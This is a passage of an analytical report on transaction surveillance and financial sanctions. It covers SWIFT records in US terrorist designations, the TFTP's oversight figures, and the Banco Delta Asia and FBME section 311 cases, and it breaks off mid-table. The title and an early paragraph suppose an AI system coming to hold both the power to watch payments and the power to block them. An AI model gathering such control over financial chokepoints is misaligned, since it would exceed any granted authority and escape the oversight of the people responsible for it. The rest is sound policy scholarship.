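# Using transaction surveillance to choose sanctions targets, and what an AI with both powers would gain

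## How payment hubs let governments watch transactions and refuse them

A government imposes economic sanctions when it forbids or penalises dealings with a foreign state, firm, bank or person, usually to change the target's conduct or weaken it. For most of the twentieth century, sanctions stopped goods at a border or barred the sanctioning country's residents from lending to the target. In *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted 52 sanctions episodes worldwide in the 1950s and 257 in the 2010s. The share that combined trade and financial measures rose from 12% to 42%. A newer kind of financial sanction shuts the target out of the institutions that carry payments between countries.

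Those institutions are few, and some are hubs, meaning institutions or systems through which a large share of a network's payments, messages or goods must pass. A government with authority over a hub can read the traffic and learn about people who have no dealings with that government (hub surveillance). It can also refuse or penalise someone's use of the hub (denial). The United States has done both on a large scale since 2001, when its Treasury began to demand records from SWIFT, the network that carries most of the world's payment messages.

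Watching payments may help officials choose which banks, firms and people to cut off. Only if it helps a great deal are the powers to watch payments and to block them worth much more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. In that case, anyone who came to hold both, including an AI system, would gain far more than a holder of one. How much it helps depends on whether officials use payment records to decide whom to cut off, since the records can also lead to arrests, support a prosecution or strengthen a negotiator's position without affecting any sanctions list.

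### One payment from Brussels to London

Suppose a Belgian firm owes a British supplier $10,500. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) uses a payment of that size, routed through four banks, as its worked example. Bank A in Brussels holds the buyer's account, and Bank B in London the supplier's. Both firms and both banks are outside the United States, but large dollar payments mostly settle on the books of US institutions, though Hong Kong runs a local system that settles in US dollars. So Bank A keeps a dollar account at Bank C in New York, and Bank B keeps one at Bank D, also in New York. These are correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another so that it can pay in the other's currency.

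The buyer orders the payment. Bank A debits the buyer and sends a payment order over SWIFT to Bank C. Dollars change hands only in New York, where Bank C reduces Bank A's dollar balance and passes the money to Bank D through an American system for large payments, such as Fedwire or CHIPS. The Federal Reserve runs Fedwire. The Clearing House runs CHIPS and reports only 42 participants and an average of about $2.01 trillion a day in 2025. Bank D raises Bank B's balance and notifies Bank B, which credits the supplier.

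| Party | What it records | How it could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, Brussels | The buyer's identity and account, the payee's details, its own dollar balance at Bank C | Refuse the buyer's order |
| SWIFT | The messages, with whatever customer details the banks put in them | Only by disconnecting a bank from the network |
| Bank C, New York | Bank A's account and the payment order | Block or reject the payment, or close Bank A's account |
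| Bank D, New York | Bank B's account and the incoming payment | Block or reject the payment, or close Bank B's account |
| Bank B, London | The supplier's identity and account, the incoming payment | Refuse to handle the payment |

SWIFT and the New York banks are different kinds of hub. SWIFT carries payment messages in many currencies for most of the world's banks, but it doesn't move the money. The cooperative that runs the network says that it doesn't monitor or control its users' messages and that banks are responsible for judging whether a payment is legal. Bank C sees only the payments it handles, but it can stop any of them.

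How much Bank C can see also depends partly on which fields the message format contains, and regulators have pressed for more of them. Most commercial payments go from bank to bank in series, as above, according to PMPG, an industry group that sets practice for payment messages. In the alternative, the cover method, Bank A sends the customer's details straight to Bank B and sends Bank C a separate order to move the covering funds. For years that second message did not name the payer or the payee. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, warned in *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009) that the missing names could make it harder for the banks in the middle to assess the risks of the payments they processed. Swift says it changed the format in 2010. The old message types ended on 22 November 2025, according to Swift's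 *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025), and a standard with richer, more structured data replaced them.

The US government gets information about Bank C's transactions through several routes rather than by watching them directly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required US banks to keep records of funds transfers above $3,000. The "travel rule" requires certain details of the payer and payee to accompany a transfer. If a technical limit has left some of them out, a bank that receives a lawful order must get them from banks earlier in the payment chain, according to *Funds Travel Regulations*, published by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, including the confidential suspicious activity reports that a bank must send when a transaction looks illicit.

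The FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, covers almost exactly the Brussels-to-London case. If a transfer between two foreign banks passes through a US bank, and a party to it is under US blocking sanctions, the US bank must block it. The bank has to accept the order and put the money into a separate interest-bearing account, and may not send it back. If the underlying deal is forbidden but no blocked party has an interest in the money, the bank rejects the payment instead. It must report either outcome within ten business days, so officials also learn from blocked payments who was still trying to pay whom.

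### Why hubs form, and who can use them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known account of this power, begins with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes (here, banks and other institutions) and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A service also becomes more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. Over time a few nodes end up with most of the ties, and leaving them becomes hard because a bank that leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays.

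In the early 1970s Citibank developed a messaging system and tried to make its correspondent banks adopt it. Other banks, especially in Europe, did not want to depend on a competitor, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative, which became a hub itself. By 1997 the European Commission had concluded that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to open its access rules, which brought in still more users. Cipriani and colleagues report that in 2020 more than 11,000 institutions used SWIFT and sent 37.7 million messages a day. They put payments through CIPS, China's alternative, at about 0.3% of SWIFT's volume, and note that most CIPS transactions still used SWIFT messages.

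Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both jurisdiction and suitable domestic institutions to use a payment hub for surveillance or exclusion. Jurisdiction means physical or legal authority over the hub. Suitable institutions are laws and agencies that can order the hub to hand over data or exclude a user, with no domestic rule or opposition strong enough to prevent it. The second condition limited the European Union. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and controlled SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, under American prodding.

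A hub lets a country interfere in business between two other countries, as with the Belgian buyer and the British supplier. This differs from the power of a large market, which a country can threaten to close.

Farrell and Newman treat watching and denying as two separate effects, the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect", and expect that a state may have one without the other. Their two case studies make the comparison:

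- At SWIFT, the US and its allies could do both. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, forbade messaging services to listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them.
- On the internet, the US could watch. It had legal powers to demand data from American technology companies, and it copied traffic from cables and exchanges. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us". But the US lacked institutions through which it could make those companies cut other states or businesses out of the network.

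The comparison is persuasive evidence that the two effects can occur separately, but it is less clear on why they did. Farrell and Newman also report that successive US administrations wanted an open internet, for commercial and political reasons. A government unable to deny access would have behaved much like one that did not want to, so the case cannot fully distinguish between the two explanations.

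Farrell and Newman expected the US and its allies to be able to use both effects "so long as they agree". They disagreed in 2018, when the US left the nuclear deal with Iran and, as Cipriani and colleagues recount, gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks or face sanctions itself. EU law did not require this, but SWIFT still suspended the banks that November, citing the stability of the financial system. The threat of American penalties seems to have been enough to make SWIFT act without European consent.

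Neither case study tests whether watching transactions makes denying them more effective. Farrell and Newman say that information from a hub helps a state to counter an adversary's moves, negotiate and frame political arguments. They come closest to linking the two effects in an aside about Britain. Citing the historian Harold James, they say that British planners knew where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them because Britain was then the centre of trade, finance and insurance. In a shorter essay of the same year, *Introducing a New Paper on ‘Weaponized Interdependence’*, Farrell and Newman (2019) doubt that even the US sanctions office always understands the networks it is using, which suggests that access to the data does not guarantee a good picture of what a sanction will do.

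### How a name gets onto the list

Most US denials of transactions begin with a designation, a formal listing that blocks a party's property or forbids dealings with it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) makes most designations. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI’s Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024) describes the procedure in an audit of 81 decisions from July 2017 to April 2018. Of these, 44 led to designations, 25 did not, and 12 were reconsiderations of existing listings.

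OFAC's staff told the auditors that US policy drives the process of choosing targets, and that they meet often with senior Treasury officials to discuss possible ones. OFAC gets leads and supporting information from several sources, including the Treasury's own intelligence office, other intelligence agencies and law enforcement. It then compiles a "target matrix", which summarises what it knows about each candidate and rates the likely impact of sanctions as low, moderate or high.

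Meanwhile, investigators compile an evidentiary memorandum. It must show "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria, a far lower standard than criminal courts require. OFAC's managers and lawyers review the memorandum, and the Department of Justice reviews it on legal grounds. The State Department usually comments, and the intelligence agencies check that publication will not expose their secrets. OFAC's director, or in some cases the Treasury Secretary, gives final approval. The target's name then appears in a press release, in the Federal Register and on the public list of "Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons".

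An agency could use hub data at two points in this procedure. The data could help to pick the target and prove the case against it. It could also help to fill in the matrix, by showing who trades with the target and who would suffer if the trade stopped. The agency might be well informed for the first purpose but badly informed for the second.

The listed party usually learns of this afterwards. It can ask OFAC to reconsider as often as it likes and can then go to court, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in a case filed in 2024. OFAC may rely on classified material that the party never sees.

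Banks do most of the enforcing. They compare new customers with the sanctions list, recheck existing customers when it changes, and screen transfers before executing them. Because names vary, the software also looks for near matches, and staff must sort real hits from false ones. According to an undated set of slides from Swift, the various lists contain some 40,000 names, and Muammar Gaddafi's has 112 spellings.

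### What the target loses

Blocking is the most severe ordinary consequence of being listed. The target still owns its property, but nobody under US jurisdiction may transfer it or deal in it without OFAC's permission. Other listings are milder. Some of the Russian firms that the US listed from 2014 onward lost access only to specified kinds of business with Americans and kept control of their assets. OFAC can also license exceptions for one applicant or for a class of transactions.

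A foreign bank can lose its US correspondent accounts if FinCEN restricts its access to them or if a US bank closes an account on its own initiative. In the Brussels example, if Bank C closed Bank A's account, all of Bank A's customers, including those no government suspects of anything, would need another route for their dollar payments. Disconnection from Swift also affects whole banks, but in all currencies. Swift lists disconnections under EU law in 2012, 2022 and 2025.

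Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners outside ordinary US jurisdiction for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where no American takes part. Farrell and Newman note that many of the penalties the US restored against Iran in 2018 were of this type and applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the US. The threat works because these firms, or their banks, need dollars.

Governments use export licensing to deny targets goods and technology. Nobody may send controlled items to a party on the US Commerce Department's Entity List without a licence. The leverage comes from American components and know-how in supply chains, and need not involve the payment system. The exclusion of the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from those supply chains in 2018 seems to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Export licensing is a useful test of how watching relates to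 denying, because the records that identify a target may come from one network and the refusal may happen in another.

Banks refuse much more than the law requires. A bank earns a small fee on a $10,500 payment, but a single mistake could cost it more than twenty times the payment itself. An older text of the FFIEC chapter puts the possible civil penalty, under some programmes, at $250,000 per violation or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Checking a small bank in a risky country may also cost more than its business brings in, so many banks drop the customer, a practice known as "de-risking". Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22% between 2011 and 2019 while the value of cross-border payments kept growing. Sanctions are only part of the reason, and the figure does not separate their effect from that of money-laundering rules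 and thin profits. Still, the consequences of a listing for its target depend on the banks' caution as well as the government's order, and a public hint of official suspicion can sometimes do damage before any order exists.

### How strong is the link between data and listing?

Governments rarely publish the evidence behind a designation in full, so claims that surveillance guided a particular sanction vary a good deal in quality. Three grades of proof cover the seven cases that follow, from 2001 to late 2026:

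- (a) An official statement that data from a hub informed the listing. Sworn testimony, a published order or an agency's own account would all count.
- (b) A match in time and content. The authorities held certain records, and soon afterwards listed parties or described conduct that those records would have revealed, but no official has connected the two.
- (c) Inference only. The authorities could have looked at the relevant traffic and had a reason to, and nothing more specific is known.

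Even grade (a) has limits. Agencies have an interest in advertising the value of their programmes, and even if data "informed" a decision, officials might have made the same one without it. Grade (b) may reflect coincidence, since the same facts might have come from an informant, an intercepted call or a newspaper. A low grade is only weak evidence that hub data played no part. The evidentiary memorandum and its exhibits would settle the matter, but they may be partly classified, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that OFAC's case records were not always complete.

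## SWIFT records and terrorist designations after 2001

In 2022 the US Treasury stated that SWIFT records had "directly informed six" of its terrorist designations over three years. This is grade (a) evidence. The statement appears in an annex to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021. The annex does not identify the six designations or explain what the records contributed to each.

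### How the Treasury got the records

The Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. OFAC began serving administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first going to a judge, on SWIFT's operations centre in the United States. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the US. In the example of the Belgian buyer and the British supplier, a subpoena to SWIFT could have given OFAC the payment order without help from any New York bank, even if the payment had been in euros.

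The programme was secret until the press disclosed it in June 2006. *The SWIFT Affair*, a book about the controversy, says the surveillance was all-embracing in 2001 and gradually narrowed afterwards. European officials questioned whether the programme complied with EU privacy law, and the US and EU reached a settlement on 28 June 2007, described in the Federal Register's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007). The Treasury set out in writing how it controlled and used the data, and the EU acknowledged the Treasury's authority to subpoena it.

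SWIFT reorganised its storage at the start of 2010. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, messages between European institutions have since stayed in its European centres, where a subpoena to its American centre cannot reach them. The US therefore needed European consent to obtain those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement but approved a revised one, which took effect on 1 August 2010. The change in storage gave the EU a bargaining position that it had lacked when a full copy of the traffic was stored in the US.

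Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, an essay in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, uses SWIFT's history to argue that law helped to create the conditions for this kind of surveillance. Heath names four legal processes: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. The last two are easy to recognise in the TFTP. The dispute over whose orders reached which server was jurisdictional politics. Legibility usually means how easily officials can read what they are trying to govern, and SWIFT's messages are very legible because they come in standard types with names and account numbers in known places. The Treasury can request certain types from certain regions and then search them, which makes its subpoena power much more useful than it would have been over an archive of free-form letters.

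Heath's argument starts earlier than Farrell and Newman's, with how law helped produce a hub worth using. It seems right for SWIFT, but the history of one network cannot show how far it applies to others.

### How a month of messages becomes a lead

The Treasury normally sends one request a month for European data, covering four weeks of messages. Each request specifies message types and regions rather than people. Counter-terrorism analysts update the evidence of current threats, lawyers review the request, and OFAC's director authorises it. The same official also approves most OFAC designations.

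Europol, the EU's police agency, then checks that the request is as narrow as the agreement requires. In the review period it received 33 requests, averaging 136 pages, and spent about two days on each. It has never found a request too broad. After this check, SWIFT hands over every message that matches the request.

The Treasury says the programme uses only 17% of SWIFT's message types, but this reveals little about the volume of messages collected, because some types are much more common than others. The Treasury keeps the number of messages secret on the grounds that terrorists could use detailed figures to avoid the message types and regions it covers. It also adjusts this coverage. After its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, it recommended adding three jurisdictions because of the threat from racially or ethnically motivated extremists, and dropping three others and two message types that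 had produced few useful leads.

The messages go into a database with no connection to any other. Before the software will run a search, an analyst must enter existing information that links the subject to terrorism or its financing. The system logs the search and its justification, and it aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 leads. The agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling. The US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019) gives a fair description of this stage as "targeted searches against a limited subset" of SWIFT's records. Critics who call the programme mass surveillance also have a fair description, but they usually mean the earlier stage, when the Treasury takes in the messages of a great many people whom nobody suspects.

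SWIFT and the European Commission each appoint overseers, who can follow searches as they happen, demand more justification and block any search. Analysts made 29,807 searches in the three years. The overseers checked all of them within one working day and queried 697, mostly as routine audits. They stopped 22 searches as analysts ran them and blocked another 92 when reviewing the logs, a total of 114, or 0.38% of all searches. About half of the 114 had search terms that were too broad, a misspelt name or two transposed digits in an account number. In the other half, the subject was too far removed from terrorism.

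A refusal rate this low could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The EU's reviewers tried to find out which by checking 20 random searches, and they found no breach. That is only mildly reassuring, because even if as many as 14% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of containing no breaches.

Analysts close most of the messages they open within a few seconds. If a transaction matters to a terrorism investigation, they write a summary, which the programme calls a lead. It may contain names, addresses, account numbers, amounts, dates, bank branches and occasionally a bill of lading, the document that lists a ship's cargo. A lead can be shared only after the overseers have finished with the search and a manager has approved its release. The Treasury generally does not tell foreign agencies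 that a lead came from the TFTP, although it labels those it sends to Europol on its own initiative.

Every TFTP search must begin with a suspect, which limits the programme's usefulness for choosing sanctions targets. An investigator who knows of one financier can find out who pays that person and whom that person pays, then search again from any contact whom evidence connects to terrorism. This can extend a known network, and the Treasury says that it has identified previously unknown supporters in this way. But nobody may comb the whole database for payments that look like terrorist finance, so the programme is poorly suited to finding a network that no one has heard of.

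### The sanctions cases that the Treasury named

Besides the figure of six, the annex describes five sanctions actions and states that the Treasury used TFTP information in the investigations behind them. The table's last column is a judgement about what payment messages are likely to show and does not come from the annex.

| Date | Target | Within the review period? | What payment messages could plausibly show |
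|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | A Kenya-based facilitator for Islamic State (ISIS) | No, earlier | Who sent the facilitator money and who received it |
| July 2019 | A leader of Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, involved in an attack on Mali's army that March | Yes | Possibly some funding, but hardly a role in the attack |
| December 2019 | A network of money launderers for Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group and party, in Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Yes | Transfers between the network's members and firms |
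| September 2021 | Hizballah financiers, facilitators and senior officials in Qatar, Kuwait and Lebanon | Yes | Cross-border transfers, but not an official's rank |
| January 2022 | Zambia-based companies used by two Hizballah financiers in Lebanon | No, later | The companies' accounts and trading partners |

The link is most believable for the December 2019 and January 2022 designations, since money laundering and the use of companies abroad leave traces in bank messages. It is least clear for the West African commander. The Treasury might have used SWIFT data to confirm an alias or find a donor, but the annex describes the commander as important because of an attack, which the Treasury must have learned about from another source.

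At most three of these five actions can be among the six designations, if all six date from the review period, because the Treasury listed the Kenya-based facilitator before the period began and the Zambian companies after it ended. The wording also differs, since saying that information was "used" in an investigation is a weaker claim than saying it "directly informed" the result.

In another case, Willkie's *ISIS financing network targeted by OFAC* (2019) reports that OFAC listed a money-exchange company and seven people in April 2019 for moving funds for ISIS. The company belonged to the Rawi Network, some of whose members OFAC had listed the previous October. The joint review's examples for 2020 include Operation Bleating, a Europol-coordinated investigation of support for ISIS-linked groups in Africa, in which TFTP data identified people who belonged to the same network. The review does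 not claim that SWIFT records led to the listings. The listings may instead have prompted the searches, since an analyst has an obvious justification for searching the payments of someone OFAC has listed as a terrorist financier.

### Six out of how many?

The formal US category for these listings, Specially Designated Global Terrorist, dates from an executive order of September 2001. Conversable Economist's *The US Treasury Review of Economic Sanctions* (2021) recounts that the Treasury claimed more than 1,600 terrorist designations in its own review of sanctions. Six is tiny by comparison, but the 1,600 built up over many years.

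Partial counts give a fairer comparison. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin (2020) told Congress in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* that the State and Treasury departments had designated 22 individuals and eight entities as global terrorists between 2 March and 30 July 2020. His successor, Janet Yellen (2021), reported 22 individuals and four entities for the following seven months in the next *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*, bringing the total to 56 in one year. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted 90 terrorist designations in the Biden administration's first year, out of 765 designations of all kinds, in *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2022). Yellen's and CNAS's counts overlap by a few weeks in early 2021, and CNAS's runs slightly past the end of the review period, but the total for the three years was probably well above 100.

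If the Treasury was counting names, SWIFT records directly informed about one terrorist listing in twenty, or fewer. But it may have been counting announcements, each of which can cover a whole network. The September 2021 action alone included more than one financier, facilitator and senior official. With the money launderers of December 2019 and the commander of July 2019, the total already seems to exceed six names. Either the six are announcements or the records informed only some of the names in each. If they are announcements, the share of names could be several times higher than one in twenty.

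The denominator is also flawed. It includes the State Department's listings, such as the Russian Imperial Movement in 2020 and Yemen's Ansarallah in January 2021 (which the department revoked a month later), whereas the six are all the Treasury's. Removing the State Department's listings would raise the share a little. TFTP data seems to have played a direct part in a minority of terrorist designations, but these counts do not support a more precise estimate.

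Sanctions were probably a minor use of the database, and a search could be worthwhile without leading to a listing. The ratio of searches to designations, roughly 5,000 for each of the six, is therefore not very useful. Almost half of all the leads went to Europol, and others went to American agencies and to countries outside the EU for their own investigations. European authorities made 508 requests for searches in the three years. The Treasury accepted the 464 that had a sufficient link to terrorism and found leads for 262 of them, 47,845 in all. For example, it supplied 237 leads on the gunman who attacked Vienna in 2020, and its data contributed to a French investigation that ended in 29 arrests.

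The number of searches also depends on things that have little to do with targeting. One investigation can take dozens of searches. A search that finds nothing may still be informative, because it suggests that a suspect avoids banks or has changed provider. In 2020, when the pandemic kept Treasury staff at home, searches fell by 54% from the year before, but that drop doesn't suggest that each search became more valuable for sanctions.

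A better measure would be how many of the listings OFAC could have made without SWIFT data, or how much later it would have made them. The annex does not address this. It was meant to show the programme's value, which is part of the agreement's test of whether the data transfers are proportionate, so the Treasury had good reason to include its best examples. The Treasury also showed the reviewers ten classified cases, which may be stronger than the published ones.

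### What the listings achieved

There is little information about the consequences of these listings. Mnuchin's report of August 2020 gives $114.7 million as the amount of terrorist-related assets that US financial institutions reported blocking, and Yellen's of March 2021 gives $66.1 million. Neither report explains the fall or separates the listings that drew on SWIFT records from the rest. Both argue that the frozen sum understates the effect, because each blocked account may have been a route for future money and allied governments often freeze assets too. That argument is reasonable, but it gives no way to tell whether a listing crippled a network or only inconvenienced it.

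In the reports, Mnuchin and Yellen both say that banks' reports of blocked property improve the Treasury's understanding of terrorist networks. One listing can therefore produce information that leads to the next. The Treasury acted against Hizballah's financiers in December 2019, September 2021 and January 2022. The earlier actions may have helped investigators find later targets, but Hizballah may also have been replacing the people it lost, or investigators may have been slowly working through an existing network.

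### Limits on purpose and evidence

The Treasury may use the records only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism and its financing. This excludes most of OFAC's work. Messages in the database might show a Russian importer paying for electronics, but an analyst could not search for them without evidence of a link to terrorism. Investigators of Iran's shell companies have instead used reports from banks.

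The limit depends partly on whom a government calls a terrorist. The global terrorist designations that Mnuchin reported in 2020 included people and entities connected with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that the US had already given the same designation. That label could in principle open much of a state's commerce to counter-terrorism searches. The joint review mentions no such search, and the overseers could block one. The possibility still suggests that a limit on the purpose of searches is firmer when someone outside the sanctioning government decides what that purpose covers.

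Some payments are outside the programme. The agreement excludes transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro payments between European accounts. SWIFT says banks send these as bulk files, which it does not archive and so could not hand over. Cash does not appear in SWIFT's messages either, and terrorist financiers use other routes that are hard to trace through them. In the French investigation, the suspects bought anonymous prepaid coupons in tobacco shops and converted them into cryptocurrency.

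A further rule restricts TFTP information to "lead purposes only". Prosecutors may not present it in a criminal court, so they have to use it to find evidence that a court can accept, for example by requesting the same records from a bank. The Treasury told the EU's reviewers that it does not and could not track where this has happened.

The rule probably matters less for sanctions, because OFAC needs only "reason to believe" and can use classified material, so a lead that is useless at trial may be more useful in a designation. The rule also makes it hard for outsiders to trace the role of SWIFT records. If investigators follow a lead to a bank and get documents there, the case file may rest on those documents, and a public announcement could be accurate without showing that the investigation began with SWIFT records. The programme could therefore have contributed to more than six listings,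 and perhaps even the Treasury does not know how many more.

The joint reviews are the main public source on this, and they have become less frequent than planned. The two sides agreed to hold the sixth review at the beginning of 2021, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2019), but it took place in March 2022. They then agreed to hold the seventh in early 2024. The Commission appears not to have published a seventh review by December 2026, so the latest public figure is still the six designations from 2018 to 2021.

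## Single banks cut off from the dollar: Banco Delta Asia, FBME and three Mexican firms

FinCEN may use the reports it collects from banks in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations as well as in intelligence work against terrorism. The Treasury may use SWIFT records for many fewer purposes. FinCEN can also find that a foreign bank is a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid American banks to deal with it. The same bureau therefore reads the reports and chooses which banks to cut off. Because it publishes its reasons, its cases are easier to examine than most designations.

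### What FinCEN can order

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 2001, lets FinCEN act when it has "reasonable grounds" to find that a foreign bank is a primary money laundering concern. FinCEN must consider how far the bank serves money launderers, how far it does legitimate business, and whether acting against it would help guard against money laundering, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2015). It can then choose among five "special measures". The first four make American banks keep records or report on the foreign bank's transactions, accounts and customers. The fifth prohibits American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, or sets conditions on those accounts. FinCEN can therefore use Section 311 to monitor a bank, to restrict its access to American banks, or to do both.

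The fifth measure requires a regulation. FinCEN publishes its finding and a proposed rule, then considers comments before issuing a final rule. It may rely on classified evidence, which it can show to a judge without showing the bank.

In 2024 Congress created a faster power for cases connected with fentanyl and other illicit opioids. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Focus on Transnational Cartels Continues* explains that FinCEN can use it by immediate order, without inviting comments first or weighing the factors listed in section 311. The law also adds a sixth measure, a ban on sending money to or from the target, which is not limited to correspondent accounts. According to Willkie's *Mexican Banks Targeted by FinCEN* (2025), the first orders of this kind also covered cryptocurrency but, unlike OFAC's blocking, did not require American banks to freeze the targets' money. FinCEN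 still uses the slower procedure, as in its October 2026 proposed rule on A7, a Russian payments network.

### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 FinCEN made a section 311 finding against Banco Delta Asia, the fourth smallest commercial bank in Macau, a self-governing Chinese territory. The bank had about 340 employees. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) alleged that the bank had served North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and that North Korea paid it a fee for access to the banking system with little oversight. The most serious allegation was that senior bank officials were working with North Korean officials to accept counterfeit dollars and put them into circulation.

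FinCEN attributed much of this to unnamed "sources" or to press reports. It also cited several multi-million-dollar wire transfers it linked to alleged crimes by a North Korean front company. If those transfers were in dollars, a bank in New York probably handled them, which makes the case grade (b) evidence that payment data contributed. But New York banks could not have seen cash deliveries to a branch in Macau or known what the bank's officials agreed to do with the cash, so most of the allegations must have come from other kinds of intelligence. In *Financial Sanctions and North Korea*, McGlynn questioned the evidence of North Korean counterfeiting and doubted that law enforcement was the real purpose.

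Although the proposed rule did not yet bind anyone, depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits, or roughly $130 million. Macau's government lent the bank money and put a three-person committee in charge. The government also froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. By July 2006 the bank's total assets were about $205 million, little more than half the value of its deposits before the finding.

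The committee's takeover gave investigators a much better view of the bank. Two accounting firms looked into the allegations, and US officials separately reviewed the bank's documents. In FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007), the final rule, the bureau reported what these reviews had found:

- In 2002 one customer linked to North Korea deposited the equivalent of more than $50 million in cash, over half of the bank's bulk cash deposits that year.
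- Two related business customers moved money for North Korean banks, and Banco Delta Asia knowingly obscured who was behind the transactions.
- The bank gave a discount to a North Korean cash depositor, and kept accepting its deposits after learning that another institution had refused them.
- Macau's own regulator had warned the bank in 2004 to tighten its checks on North Korean banks or scale the business down.

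One accounting firm warned that its work was not a reliable audit, because it doubted that the bank's records were complete. FinCEN agreed, having found North Korean accounts that the bank had not shown the firm. Even so, the 2007 evidence of deceptive transactions and poor controls is much stronger than anything FinCEN published in 2005. It offers less support for the claim that senior officials had agreed to circulate counterfeits.

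FinCEN says it based its 2007 conclusions mainly on the accounting firm's review and the bank's own documents, so it got its best published evidence after the damage had begun. The threat of being cut off from the dollar had made the bank easier to inspect, whereas the usual argument for combining the two powers is that surveillance helps choose whom to cut off.

The bank admitted to some of its North Korean business. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that it bought 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in three years, on a commission of $1.50 an ounce. It therefore earned about $440,000 on sales that reportedly raised $120 million for North Korea. Other banks that stood to earn similar sums had an obvious reason to drop their North Korean customers, because keeping them could mean losing a dollar account.

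Treasury officials told Congress in 2006 that about two dozen institutions around the world had cut back or ended their business with North Korea. No order required this, but FinCEN had told banks that its section 311 findings were also meant to warn the global financial community. In 2007, the US agreed during nuclear talks that North Korea could have its frozen money back. Commercial banks still refused to handle it, even though Washington now wanted the payment to go through. The money moved only after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank agreed to pass it on.

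The ban took effect in April 2007, but it had little left to prohibit because FinCEN knew of no American bank that still held an account for Banco Delta Asia. FinCEN repealed the rule 13 years later, in a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia* (2020). It also withdrew its finding, but said it would reassess whether the bank was still a concern.

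### FBME's fight over suspicious activity reports

FBME, a bank with a Tanzanian charter that operated mainly in Cyprus, challenged FinCEN in court. The judge believed it was the first legal challenge to a section 311 rule. The court's opinions are unusually informative about how FinCEN uses banks' confidential reports to justify cutting someone off from the dollar.

In its July 2014 finding, FinCEN alleged that FBME's customers included the head of a drug-trafficking network, a recipient of money from a financier for Hizballah, and a front company for a Syrian weapons programme under US sanctions. It also gave totals from suspicious activity reports that other institutions had filed about FBME. Between November 2006 and March 2013, the bank had taken part in at least 4,500 suspicious transfers through US correspondent accounts, worth at least $875 million. In the year from April 2013, it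 had sent at least $387 million in transfers that showed signs of money laundering.

This is grade (a) evidence that hub surveillance informed the decision. FinCEN could combine reports from different banks and years and see a pattern that no single correspondent bank could.

FBME could not see these confidential reports, and argued that it could not defend itself against transfers that FinCEN would not identify. In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2016), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument because FinCEN had relied on the totals and had published them. But he found that FinCEN had not properly answered the bank's criticisms of those totals, and called part of its response "hollow generalities". He sent the matter back to FinCEN that September and kept the rule on hold.

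FinCEN published fuller answers that December, and Judge Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted them in *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Mnuchin* (2017).

| FBME's objection | FinCEN's answer | The judge's view in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The reports include many lawful transactions | Their main value was in what they described, especially shell companies with no apparent business; FBME's weak controls probably made the totals too low | A reasonable inference, since FinCEN had evidence that FBME evaded controls |
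| The suspicious transfers were only 0.55% of all its transfers, and 0.81% by value | Total volume shows the danger better; judging by share would let large banks pass large illicit sums | The law does not require a proportion |
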